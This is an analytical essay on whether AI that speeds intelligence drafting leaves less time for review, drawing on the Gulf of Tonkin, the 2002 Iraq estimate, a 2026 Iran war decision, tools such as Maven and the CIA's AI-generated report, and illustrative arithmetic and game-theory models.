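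At about half past one the patrol's commander, Captain John Herrick, cabled that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports, and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked the Navy's Pacific commander to confirm that the attack had happened. After about four hours the Pacific commander was satisfied that it had, largely because of intercepted North Vietnamese messages that seemed to describe the battle. Johnson announced the strikes on television shortly before midnight, and three days later Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which authorized him to use force in Southeast Asia.

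Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, re-examined the messages in a classified study, *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*. He concluded that the second attack never happened and that the agency had presented its intercepts in a way that kept the full story from decision makers, according to NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). The messages that officials had taken for battle reports were probably about the 2 August fight and the recovery of boats damaged in it. A press report carried in History News Network's *Robert J. Hanyok* said that, in his account, intelligence officers had "deliberately skewed" the evidence.

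Louis Giles, an NSA official, wrote the 2005 paper as a rebuttal. He found Hanyok's case against the second attack convincing but disputed some of his other statements, and Hanyok replied in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). Their dispute bears on whether more time would have helped. A day's delay would probably have exposed an honest misreading, because ships and aircraft could have searched for wreckage in daylight and a second linguist could have checked the translations and times of the messages. But if analysts had left out the contrary messages, reviewers in Washington would have needed the raw intercepts, just as the coordinators of the Iraq estimate needed the CIA's cables on Curveball.

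The contrary evidence did not come out even after years of delay. Hanyok's article appeared in a classified NSA journal in early 2001, and a researcher requested it in April 2004. According to the National Security Archive, The New York Times reported that senior NSA officials feared its release would invite uncomfortable comparisons with the Iraq intelligence. The agency released the article in late 2005.

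AI software that translated every intercept, including those the analysts had set aside, might have shown within an hour that the North Vietnamese crews were talking about salvage. But someone would have had to request those translations. Johnson asked whether the attack in the Gulf of Tonkin had happened, and he wanted a yes in time for a broadcast that evening, in an election year. He set that deadline himself, since the targets in North Vietnam would still have been there the next day.

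More time might have prevented that week's strikes and vote without preventing the wider war. Johnson's aides had drafted a congressional resolution months earlier, and Hanyok writes that it gave Johnson the charter "he had wanted".

### Who read the Iraq intelligence

Johnson at least asked for a check, whereas in October 2002 most senators did not read the checks that the agencies had already made. The Iraq estimate was 92 pages long, with a five-page summary. Jackson, in *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, cites two counts of its readers. Congressional aides who guarded the classified text told The Washington Post in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the summary. In a 2007 survey by The Hill, 22 people who had been senators in 2002 said they had read all of it. Jackson suspects the second number is inflated, because by then it was embarrassing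 to admit otherwise. By either count, more than three-quarters of the Senate voted without reading the full text.

Lack of time doesn't explain well why so few senators read the estimate. They had it for more than a week before they voted, and someone reading 30 pages an hour needs about three hours for its 92 pages. Bob Graham, the intelligence committee's chairman, did read it and said its many dissents and conditions led him to vote no. Jackson doubts that wider reading would have produced many more no votes, because even the State Department's sceptics saw signs of a limited Iraqi effort to acquire nuclear capabilities.

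Members of Congress read the summary if they read anything, so an extra day spent checking the key judgments against the body would have benefited nearly everyone who voted, while an extra week spent improving page 70 would have benefited perhaps six senators.

The president's circle got its intelligence in other ways, including daily briefings. Kerr and colleagues, the retired officers who reviewed the CIA's performance, thought these briefings influenced policy beyond what the written, coordinated papers said. Face to face, analysts probably sounded more certain than the evidence allowed. The reviewers also wrote that the agencies' quick, confident answers led policymakers to overestimate how much the agencies knew. This is a reason to worry about any tool that makes confident answers quicker to produce.

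They also wrote that policymakers had accepted the prewar technical analysis of Iraqi weapons, which was wrong. They judged that the analysis of what Iraq would be like after Saddam Hussein, including how its ethnic and tribal factions would react, was largely accurate but had "little or no impact" on policy. They added that national estimates had seldom carried great weight, although officials often used them to promote their own agendas. As former intelligence officers, they had an interest in showing that policymakers had ignored good work, but they were equally blunt about the failure on weapons.

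If they are right, a more careful weapons estimate could have mattered, because policymakers deferred to the agencies on that subject. An extra month on the post-war papers would probably have changed nothing.

### The decision to attack Iran in February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel opened a war with Iran by killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American analysts had already judged that this would probably not bring down the government. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a New York Times reconstruction, reports that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented a war plan to Trump on 11 February. US analysts assessed it overnight. They judged that it could achieve two of its aims, killing Khamenei and crippling Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours, but considered the other two, a popular uprising and a new secular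 government, detached from reality. The next day the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, told Trump that the regime-change scenarios were "farcical". Trump said that regime change would be "their problem", and his decision did not depend on it.

Trump received other warnings. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that a major campaign would drain American stocks of missile interceptors and that Iran might block the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas trade. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026, in an account summarized by Ynetnews, that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, also warned him in an Oval Office meeting days before the war. She reportedly said that killing Khamenei could bring a harder-line government to power, and that Iran would probably try to close the strait and attack American forces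 and allies.

The NIC also completed a classified assessment about a week before the attack, according to The Times of Israel. Two people familiar with the assessment told Price and Jalonick (2026, *U.S. intel assessment*) that the NIC had judged that neither limited air strikes nor a long campaign would be likely to produce a new government, even if Iran's leaders died. The White House would not say whether Trump had received the assessment.

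Much of this comes from unnamed officials, some of whom had reason to distance themselves from a war that was going badly. The NIC's judgment on regime change is harder to dismiss as hindsight, because The Washington Post reported it on 7 March (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), the day before Iran's clerics chose Khamenei's son as his successor.

Trump set the date and moved it several times. *All the President's men*, an earlier New York Times reconstruction by Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues, reports that in January he agreed to wait until Israel had finished its defensive preparations. American carriers and aircraft also needed time to reach the region. In the last week, he postponed the attack again for a final round of talks with Iran. Neither reconstruction reports that he delayed to let analysts finish their work. Then the CIA learned that Khamenei and other senior officials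 would be at his compound on Saturday morning, and the two governments chose that hour for the attack. Trump's negotiators had told him that a deal would probably take months, but this opportunity would last only one morning.

On 26 February Caine told Trump that he had until four o'clock the next afternoon to give the order, and Trump gave it with 22 minutes to spare. Several advisers said that he had effectively made up his mind weeks before. If they are right, the real deadline had already passed when the NIC finished its assessment, although a reviewer working to the 27 February deadline would have thought there was still a week left.

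#### What officials told Congress

On 18 March Senator Jon Ossoff asked Gabbard whether the intelligence agencies had assessed that Iran posed an "imminent nuclear threat", as the White House had claimed. She answered that only the president could determine what was imminent. Specialists told Jacobson (2026), in *Gabbard says president, not intelligence community, determines imminent threats. Is that true?*, that warning of imminent threats is central to her job. Watkins reports in *US intelligence agencies 'not responsible'* that Gabbard had earlier assessed that Iran had not tried to rebuild its uranium enrichment after American strikes in June 2025.

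Calling a threat imminent means claiming that the adversary has set a deadline. If only the president may judge that claim, no agency checks whether the haste is necessary. Ratcliffe was willing to judge it, and ABC News (2026) reported his testimony that Iran had posed an "immediate threat", for which he cited, among other things, its missile build-up during the talks. Joe Kent, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, had resigned over the war the day before the testimony, writing that Iran posed no imminent threat. PBS reported that he then said in an interview that he and other key decision makers were "not allowed" to give the president their views.

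At the hearing, Gabbard declined to say whether she had warned Trump about the strait (Tucker, Klepper and Groves, *Tulsi Gabbard won't say whether she warned Trump*, Associated Press, 2026). Ratcliffe said analysis on the subject had gone to the White House (The Washington Times, 2026). Two days earlier, Trump had claimed that "nobody" foresaw Iran's missile attacks on the Gulf states.

#### The criticism and the defence

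Treverton blames the missing process. The administration had cut the NSC staff by half in May 2025, to about 150 people. It had also made the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs members who attend only when needed. In earlier administrations, the deputy heads of departments debated options and intelligence assessments before the president chose. Later accounts place Ratcliffe in the main meetings, so Treverton goes too far in concluding that the intelligence agencies played no part in the decision. But the final meeting left out Gabbard, as well as the Treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to manage the oil disruption. Kennedy's secret group in 1962 had included his Treasury secretary.

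Even a larger staff might not have changed the outcome. Vice President JD Vance told Trump in person that the war was a bad idea and then promised to support him.

The administration argues that the president heard the evidence and used his authority. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, wrote that he had strong evidence Iran would attack first, that he would never decide on war "in a vacuum", and that the Constitution and the voters had given him the decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said of the danger to the strait, "We planned for it." The constitutional point is sound, and other presidents have also overruled their analysts. A leader can knowingly accept a risk, but Trump's statement that nobody had foreseen the attacks on the Gulf states makes it harder to believe that he did so here.

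O'Neill (2026), in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, attributes the failure to the president's decision-making, not the analysis. *Missing Intelligence*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly contrasts excellent intelligence for targeting with its limited influence on policy. This view fits the question of regime change better than the question of Iran's military strength. The Middle East Forum's *The Biggest Intelligence Failure of the Iran War* (2026) argues that US agencies had undercounted Iran's missiles by more than 1,000. The Forum is a harsh critic of the agencies and has also dismissed the NIC's assessment as politically motivated.

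The count matters because Trump did accept the overnight analysts' judgment that crippling Iran's power to threaten its neighbours was achievable, and he kept that aim. Nearly six months later Iran was still attacking ships in the strait. Caine and Gabbard were warning about the same strait while the overnight judgment stood. Coordination would have required the agencies to compare these judgments and say how long "achievable" would take and what Iran could do in the meantime. The president was listening to the analysts on this question, but one night was too short for that work.

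More review could also have improved the CIA's scenarios for Iran after Khamenei. The agency set out several outcomes because it could not confidently predict which would occur. Mazzetti and colleagues report that senior officials seized on the one in which pragmatic Revolutionary Guard officers took power and cooperated with Washington. A reviewer might have insisted on a rough likelihood for each outcome, which would have made it harder for officials to choose the most convenient one.

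### When review time is the limit

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the fourth premise matters. Suppose an extra week of review raises the chance of catching a decisive error from 30 to 50 percent. If the leader would act on the correction eight times in ten, the extra week lowers the chance of going to war because of that error by 16 percentage points. If the leader would act on it one time in ten, the reduction is 2 points.

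Review time is the limiting factor when the leader has asked a question whose answer could still change his decision, and someone in the government has the missing information but can't deliver it before the deadline. Tonkin comes close. Johnson wanted to know whether the attack had happened, Herrick doubted it, and daylight was a few hours away. Cuba would have been such a case if a newspaper had printed the story on 17 October. The overnight judgment about Iran's military power may be a real case.

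When a leader has chosen the policy before the analysis arrives, as with post-war Iraq and regime change in Iran, the limit is the leader's willingness to listen. More hours of checking would have improved those assessments but would not have given them more influence. Faster analysis might help in such cases if it arrived while the leader was still undecided. The NIC could, for instance, have delivered its Iran assessment in mid-January, when Trump first threatened to strike and the carriers had not yet arrived. He had held strong views on Iran for decades, so even this might have failed, but it would have had a better chance than a paper finished a week before the war.

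Leaders' willingness to wait can also grow with time. Kennedy leaned towards a strike on Tuesday and chose a blockade on Saturday, and better photographs did not cause the change. A president who receives a finished estimate on the first day may decide that day and lose the time in which he might have come to doubt his plan, even if the estimate is accurate and fully checked.

When a leader sets the deadline, the two limits are hard to separate, because a president who wants more checking can usually order it. Johnson, for example, could have waited for daylight. A faster draft removes one reason to wait. This matters most when the leader is undecided and would have waited for the analysis, and little when the leader has already decided. In a crisis, reviewers may not know whether the leader has decided.

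## Which stages of intelligence work AI speeds up

The argument that a faster draft can take away a leader's reason to wait rests first on the premise that AI shortens the stages before review far more than review itself. Most of the public evidence comes from officials' speeches, and no agency seems to have published how many hours each stage took before and after it adopted AI. Officials describe large gains in handling raw material and more recent gains in drafting, but very little progress in getting agencies to agree.

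### Translating calls and labelling pictures

An analyst can't use an intercepted phone call until someone has identified the speakers and translated what they said. The NSA's Human Language Technology program now automates both tasks in more than 90 languages, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. Analysts can then sort through millions of intercepted messages and concentrate on the few that matter.

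People still have to judge what the words mean. In the Country X call about a delivery of "fuel", software would probably translate the word correctly, but a linguist would still have to work out that the speaker meant heating oil. Machine sorting is also risky because if the software ranks a call as unimportant, no linguist hears it, and a reviewer who sees only the selected calls can't tell that it is missing. In Hanyok's account of the Gulf of Tonkin, people at the NSA made a similar selection by hand.

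The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial pictures. Its analysts first run *computer vision*, software that recognizes objects in pictures, to help decide which images to look at, and then work out what the objects mean. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the agency's associate director for operations, described this routine in June 2026 in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*.

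Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), gave a rare figure for speed in a 2025 interview, The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*. He said latency, the delay before the agency's models produce detections, had "improved 80%" in one year. If he meant that the delay had fallen by 80 percent, the models were delivering results five times as fast. He also explained why people have to train the models. A face at an airport passport gate fills about 80 percent of the camera's view, but an object that NGA needs to identify from space may fill 0.02 percent, and its owner is often trying to hide it.

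Much of this speed goes into examining pictures that nobody would otherwise have looked at. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar Technologies said one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Software that labels those images lets an agency examine more of them, but doesn't save it 85 years of work, because the agency would never have done that work by hand. An analyst writing about Country X might find that software had already labelled last spring's pictures of the missile base, and could compare them with today's without waiting for an officer to buy commercial ones.

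### Searching and summarising

AI search finds more than people do, and finds it sooner. Operation Sable Spear, a 2019 investigation of Chinese fentanyl trafficking, used AI to search unclassified data. It found twice as many companies and 400 percent more people than human analysts working alone, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024). Someone may have to verify each name before an agency relies on it, so a better search can reduce the time spent gathering information but increase the time spent checking it.

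The CIA built Osiris, a platform that uses *large language models*, AI systems that generate text, to summarize news, social media and other open sources. Analysts can also question it through a chatbot. All 18 U.S. intelligence agencies use it, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC*, a trade summary from August 2026. The Defense Intelligence Agency has put its own model, ChatDIA, on a top-secret network. These accounts don't include an error rate for the summaries or the time analysts spend checking them.

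An analyst still has to decide which sources to trust and notice what a summary leaves out. Omissions can be hard to notice. The 2002 Iraq estimate lost several caveats when people condensed it, and the shorter version read well without them.

### Drafting and the CIA's first AI-generated report

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He was speaking at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a group that promotes American technology in the competition with China. Ellis also said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in 2025. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* lists data processing and translation among them.

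Journalists and the event's host described the report differently. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) called it the first to be written "without human involvement", and The Decoder, relaying Politico, called it fully autonomous. SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the host's own summary, called it only "AI-assisted". The difference matters for review because an analyst who used AI assistance may have chosen the sources, corrected the text and taken responsibility for it, while a fully autonomous report would have had no analyst doing these things.

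Neither of the fuller news stories, the Defense One and Government Executive versions of *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), names the report's subject, the people who checked it or the readers who received it. Government Executive adds that humans would be "looped into the process", but this refers to tools the CIA plans to introduce later.

In Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), one attendee connected the report with the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs spies. If he was right, the report may have passed on what a source said rather than judged what it meant, which would be a much smaller step than an AI-written estimate. But he was an enthusiastic witness and not always careful, presenting a doubling of the CIA's technology reporting as a "200% increase".

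The tools Ellis announced would come closer to the estimates. He said that within two years the CIA would build AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms. They would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards, but would not "do the thinking for our analysts". Within a decade, he said, officers would manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

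But drafting is hard to separate from thinking. The drafter in the Country X example notices her assumption about fuelling because she has to write it down. If software writes that sentence, she has to find the assumption in a finished text. Some of the drafting hours that AI saves were therefore also hours of checking, which the first premise leaves out.

Machine drafts may also be harder to read critically. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. It adds that the models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. Reviewers would then have more to check in each draft, which would use up part of the time saved earlier.

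### What other agencies have disclosed

NGA had said more about its machine-made products ten months before Ellis spoke. In June 2025 Whitworth announced that the agency was circulating intelligence that "has not been touched by human hands", as Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported. NGA puts a border around each of these products with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label shows whether a machine analysed the image, sent out the product, or both. Whitworth wanted military commanders, the defense secretary and the president to have this information so they could ask further questions.

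He still thought a human needed to double-check the models in work such as targeting and warning. An image product is also easier to check than a written judgment. A reader can count the trucks in a picture of a base but has no comparable way to check a judgment that Country X intends to attack. It is not public whether the CIA's report carried a label like NGA's.

Foreign services have disclosed less. Semafor reported that Britain's MI6 was already using AI in 2024 but didn't specify for which stages. Sir Richard Moore, a former head of MI6, said at the SCSP event that AI shortened the time between picking up information on a battlefield and acting on it, which is a claim about targeting.

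In a June memo, the White House told defense and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, ExecutiveBiz reports. In September, Ellis said that the CIA was already giving its officers advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*. The MeriTalk article doesn't mention a second AI-generated report or any rule for checking one.

### The parts of review that software can do

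Ellis's AI coworkers would shorten part of review as well as the work before it, because comparing a draft with professional standards is a form of review. They could flag a judgment that lacks a likelihood, or a sentence that mixes likelihood with confidence. They could also compare an estimate's key judgments with its body, which in 2002 might have found the missing caveats and the misplaced dissent on African uranium in minutes.

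AI could also help reviewers trace a judgment back to its evidence. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* (July 2026) points out that a finished paper usually omits the steps behind it, such as the alternative hypotheses the analyst considered and the biases she saw in her sources. With well-designed AI tools, the analyst could record each step in a log that others can search and audit. A reviewer of the Iraq estimate could have used such a log to trace the figure of 500 tons of chemical weapons back to one tanker truck. This is a proposal, and a log helps only if someone has time to question its entries.

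Software has begun to speed up the approval U.S. agencies need before they share intelligence with an ally. An official has to confirm that the rules allow the release, which is notoriously slow. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System includes a tool that tracks these rules, processes requests and automatically sends out products that are cleared for release, according to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed. Software suits this task because it involves comparing a document with written policy, whereas an agency head approving an estimate has no written rule for deciding whether another country will attack.

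### Coordination, source checks and senior approval

The slowest stages are those where one person needs something from another. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes analysts who receive machine-generated correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to comment, for someone to validate the sources, or for approval. This is one author's description, without measurements, but it fits what these stages require. A program can list every difference between two drafts, but it can't commit the State Department to either. It can show that two informants tell suspiciously similar stories, but the officers who handle the informants must agree to compare names.

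Part of the delay is waiting, which AI could reduce without shortening review. A draft may sit for two days in the inbox of an Energy Department analyst who needs only three hours to read it. If software sent her the draft's four paragraphs on centrifuges and her department's earlier positions within a minute, she would answer sooner and still spend three hours reading. The first premise is therefore weaker for elapsed time than for working hours.

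Agencies could also choose to give people a smaller part in these stages. New guidelines on AI don't directly specify how much human involvement its use requires, according to a July 2026 Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2026). The report also says the Pentagon's revised principles for choosing battle targets allow AI to start an action while humans monitor it, whereas humans now take the first step. The guidelines, as reported, would not stop an agency from taking a similar approach to approving an intelligence paper.

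Some writers inside the profession want to abandon the sequence of collection, analysis and dissemination. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), also in *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes a framework in which these stages happen at the same time and adapt to one another. Such a system would have no obvious moment for agencies to coordinate, since the text they agreed on at noon might have changed by one o'clock. Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, was more cautious at the SCSP event. He wanted analysts to experiment widely with AI but keep its unrefined output away from policymakers, which would require a point at which people decide that a product is ready.

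### What the Maven figures measure

The U.S. military uses the Maven Smart System to find and choose targets. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to bring AI to combat forces. The system puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the U.S. command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources. Computer vision marks a possible target, a person confirms the label, and the system ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it. The user can order the strike from the same screen. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said that people did this work on eight or nine separate systems before Maven.

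The best-known figure comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that tested Maven in its Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS quotes this from an assessment of the exercises but doesn't identify the assessor. The figure measures staffing rather than speed, and it compares an exercise with a war, where the enemy was real and the data were probably messier.

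The other well-known figure comes from Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of Project Maven. He said in a March 2026 interview that before these tools, people spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and about 3 percent analysing it. He was speaking from memory and didn't cite a time study, and he has good reason to be proud of the programme. In Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, an anonymous NGA official estimated that language models make targeting five times as fast, in addition to the tenfold gain from computer vision.

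None of these figures measures how fast agencies can write an estimate. A targeting cell has to determine whether an object is a missile launcher and which aircraft can reach it, and most of that work is bringing the data together. Analysts writing an estimate have to judge what a government intends, and six agencies can disagree about that even when they have all the data. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour, but its explainer gives no comparison of error rates to support this and relies partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, which sells the system.

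### The arithmetic of a 21-day estimate

The share of the work that AI can't speed up limits how much faster the whole can get done, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose an estimate takes 21 days, with 14 for gathering and drafting and 7 for review. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are not far from those of a fast-track estimate. If AI does the gathering and drafting ten times as fast, the 14 days shrink to 1.4 and the whole estimate takes 8.4 days, which is only 2.5 times as fast. Even if gathering and drafting took no time, the estimate would still need 7 days of review and would be done only 3 times as fast.

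| | Gathering and drafting | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 14 days | 7 days | 21 days |
| First part ten times as fast | 1.4 days | 7 days | 8.4 days |
| First part takes no time | 0 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| First part ten times as fast, estimate due in 3 days | 1.4 days | 1.6 days | 3 days |

If 97 percent of the work is gathering data, as in Cukor's proportions, and AI does it ten times as fast, the whole job becomes almost 8 times as fast. If gathering took no time at all, the job would be about 33 times as fast. The October 2002 estimate, by contrast, took 11 days of gathering and drafting and 8 of review, so AI could have made it at most about 2.4 times as fast unless somebody also shortened the review. An official who has watched Maven work might well expect a larger speedup for an estimate than its stages allow.

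The bottom row of the table shows the dangerous case. Without AI, a manager whose White House contact wants an estimate in three days has to refuse or offer something less formal, because gathering and drafting alone take two weeks. With AI, gathering and drafting take 1.4 days, so he can agree, but reviewers get only the remaining 1.6 days, less than a quarter of what they had before. Accepting the deadline cuts review time even if nobody decides that review matters less.

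The table also shows why a manager in a hurry would look to review for further time savings. Before AI, review took a third of the schedule, so he could cut elsewhere. Once the first part takes 1.4 days, review takes five-sixths of the total. Even software that did the first part instantly could save only another 1.4 days, while cancelling a second coordination meeting might save two days without costing money.

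These results depend on review still taking 7 days. If software took over the comparison with standards and removed some of the waiting, review might take only 5 days and the whole estimate 6.4 days. If machine drafts contained more hidden errors, review might take 9 days and the whole estimate 10.4 days, still about half the time needed without AI. In either case, review would take more than three-quarters of the schedule.

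### The pressure on managers

In a speech on 30 June 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe said that the agency's culture had too often put "process over speed" (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). He promised to "take smart risks" with AI and said the agency couldn't wait for a risk-free approach. He also said that good intelligence needs good judgment and that "only people can decide which path to follow". The speech was about technology and operations, not estimates, so it isn't evidence that he wants less review of estimates.

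Ratcliffe's main example, though, was a review process that had become too slow for the technology it governed. The CIA used to take up to 24 months to buy a new technology and at least nine more to assess its security, by which time the product was out of date. His goal is to complete most purchases within six months, and he described removing red tape and delegating authority "to the lowest possible level". This may be a sensible way to buy software, but a manager who applied it to an estimate would let a branch chief approve a document that the heads of the agencies now approve together.

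Readers of intelligence add to the pressure. In September 2026 Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, wrote in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, another article in the CIA's journal, that the pace of technology was increasing the demand for radical change in how agencies serve their customers. The article warned that without such change the agencies could become obsolete before they knew it. The worry is reasonable, because a president who can get a fluent answer from a commercial chatbot in a minute may not see why the agencies need a week. Managers who fear losing that reader will find it easier to shorten coordination meetings than to explain why they are needed.

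The number of reviewers matters as much as the number of days. Ellis said in September that in five years he wanted the CIA to have "an elite workforce" and "a minimal workforce". Suppose a reviewer has 15 hours a week for other people's drafts. She can spend five hours on each of three drafts, but if AI lets the same authors produce ten, she has only an hour and a half for each, even if deadlines stay the same. The CIA is also taking on its largest class of Directorate of Operations officers in 20 years. These officers recruit and handle sources, so they could help with source checks, but analysts do most of the reading and arguing in coordination.

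## Whether the time saved goes to review

Faster drafting helps reviewers only if the deadline stays roughly where it was and enough people remain to do the reviewing. In the 21-day example, AI cuts gathering and drafting from 14 days to 1.4, which frees 12.6 days. If the White House still wants the estimate on day 21, reviewers have 19.6 days instead of 7. If it wants the estimate on day 3, they have 1.6. Each day the deadline moves earlier takes a day from review, and a deadline of day 8.4 leaves reviewers with the original 7 days.

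The president and the reviewers can also share the time saved. With delivery on day 12, the president has the estimate nine days sooner than before AI, and reviewers still get 10.6 days, about 50% more than before. A wide range of delivery dates would give both an earlier estimate and more time for review. To support the argument's second premise, that the saved time does not go to review, one must therefore explain why delivery dates would move up by most of the time saved, or why too few reviewers would remain to use the days they get.

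### The case that AI buys time to think

Officials who favour AI usually promise both speed and quality. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said that AI systems "can help accelerate the speed of commanders' decisions" and make them more accurate. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) quote her in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, a Carnegie Endowment article, and explain the reasoning. A system saves analysts time by collecting and combining information faster than they could, and may find trends that they would miss. Drew Cukor's account of targeting before Maven, when people had little time left for analysis, is consistent with this view.

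Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands U.S. forces in the Middle East, made the military version of this case in a video briefing on 11 March 2026, during the Iran war. He said that AI tools sift huge amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (quoted in Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). He also said that processes that used to take hours or days now take seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when (Chatham House, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026).

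In Cooper's argument, the time AI saves goes toward faster decisions. A commander who decides before the enemy can react has used up that time, so any improvement in the decision has to come from better data, not longer thought. This is sensible in a battle, where a missile launcher may drive away while people deliberate, but it does little to support the claim that an estimate would get more checking. His assurance about final decisions covers who makes them, but not how long that person has to look at the evidence.

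The claim that the time saved goes to review is more plausible for work an analyst can do alone. If she receives translated calls and labelled pictures on the first morning, she can spend the afternoon considering other explanations for the trucks at Country X's missile base, without needing agreement from anyone outside her office. Coordination and red-teaming depend on other people not moving the deadline.

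### The Taiwan blockade workshop

Chivvis and Kavanagh studied how AI might affect a decision at the top of government. They discussed an invented crisis, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, with a group of technology and regional experts. At one point they offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences.

The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system and why it was making its recommendations, and they wanted to weigh its advice against that of the human specialists in the room. They had to decide whether to trust the AI, as they would any other adviser. AI also produces more data, which officials have to authenticate and fit together. The scenario included a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Doubt about the video would slow officials down, while public anger over it could push Congress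 to demand a tougher response before anyone had exposed the fake.

This is weak evidence against the second premise. The time the experts spent asking about the software was not necessarily spent checking the intelligence on China. A minister who asks why the system recommends a strike might learn that the case depends on one informant, or only how the software ranks options. The assistant was also imaginary and new to the group, and the article gives no timings or comparison with a group without AI. Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend training officials to use such tools quickly when time is short. If the training works, some of the questioning that slowed the workshop will probably disappear.

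They also describe the opposite danger, that officials who think very highly of an AI system may hesitate to contradict it, especially under time pressure. One expert compared having an AI at a National Security Council meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Officials could instead use the system to challenge their preferred plan and widen the range of options, which would take longer but might produce a better decision.

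### A finished-looking draft on day two

Without AI, there is no estimate to deliver for two weeks, which gives reviewers some protection from a president's staff asking to read it early. With AI, a complete draft with key judgments, likelihoods and confidence levels exists by day 2, and it looks much like the version the agency heads will approve later. An aide who knows about the draft will ask to see it, and a manager who refuses must explain what the remaining days are for.

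Once the president has read the draft, review can only correct what he already believes. If he reads on Tuesday that an attack by Country X is "likely", and the correction to "roughly even chance" reaches him the following Monday, he may already have promised support to the prime minister of a neighbouring country.

This is a prediction, and a disciplined White House could avoid the problem by refusing to look at drafts. But leaders already ask for judgments at very short notice. American analysts, for example, had one night to assess Israel's plan for war with Iran.

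### When a rival may not wait

Fear that the other side will strike first may also give a president a better reason to hurry. A simple game shows when that fear makes skipping review rational. Suppose Country X and its neighbour each suspect the other of planning an attack. Each government can wait for its agencies to review the intelligence, or act at once on the draft. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a better outcome for that government.

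| | Country X waits | Country X acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Neighbour waits** | 3 each | Neighbour 0, Country X 2 |
| **Neighbour acts** | Neighbour 2, Country X 0 | 1 each |

Both governments do best if both wait, because reviewers on each side then have time to discover that the other side's trucks are on an exercise. If only one acts, it gains surprise but starts a war it may not have needed, and the one that waited has the worst outcome.

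Let *p* be the probability that Country X waits. If the neighbour waits, it gets 3 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, an expected payoff of 3*p*. If it acts, it gets 2 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, an expected payoff of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Waiting is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which happens when *p* is above one half. The same calculation holds for Country X. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to wait as long as it trusts the other enough.

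If the payoff for acting alone rises from 2 to 4, the neighbour can expect 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, from acting. That is always 1 more than the 3*p* it can expect from waiting, so it acts whatever it believes about Country X. Country X reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Between these two cases, the trust needed to wait rises steeply. With a payoff of 2.5, *p* has to be above two thirds, and with a payoff of 3, the two choices are only equal even if the rival is certain to wait.

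AI could change these numbers in either direction. Software that finds more of an enemy's launchers or leaders makes a surprise attack more rewarding, while software that detects an enemy's preparations makes waiting safer. If early warning means that a side that waits while the other acts gets a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0, waiting is the better choice whenever *p* is above one third. Faster analysis can also shorten the time a government is exposed while it waits for its agencies.

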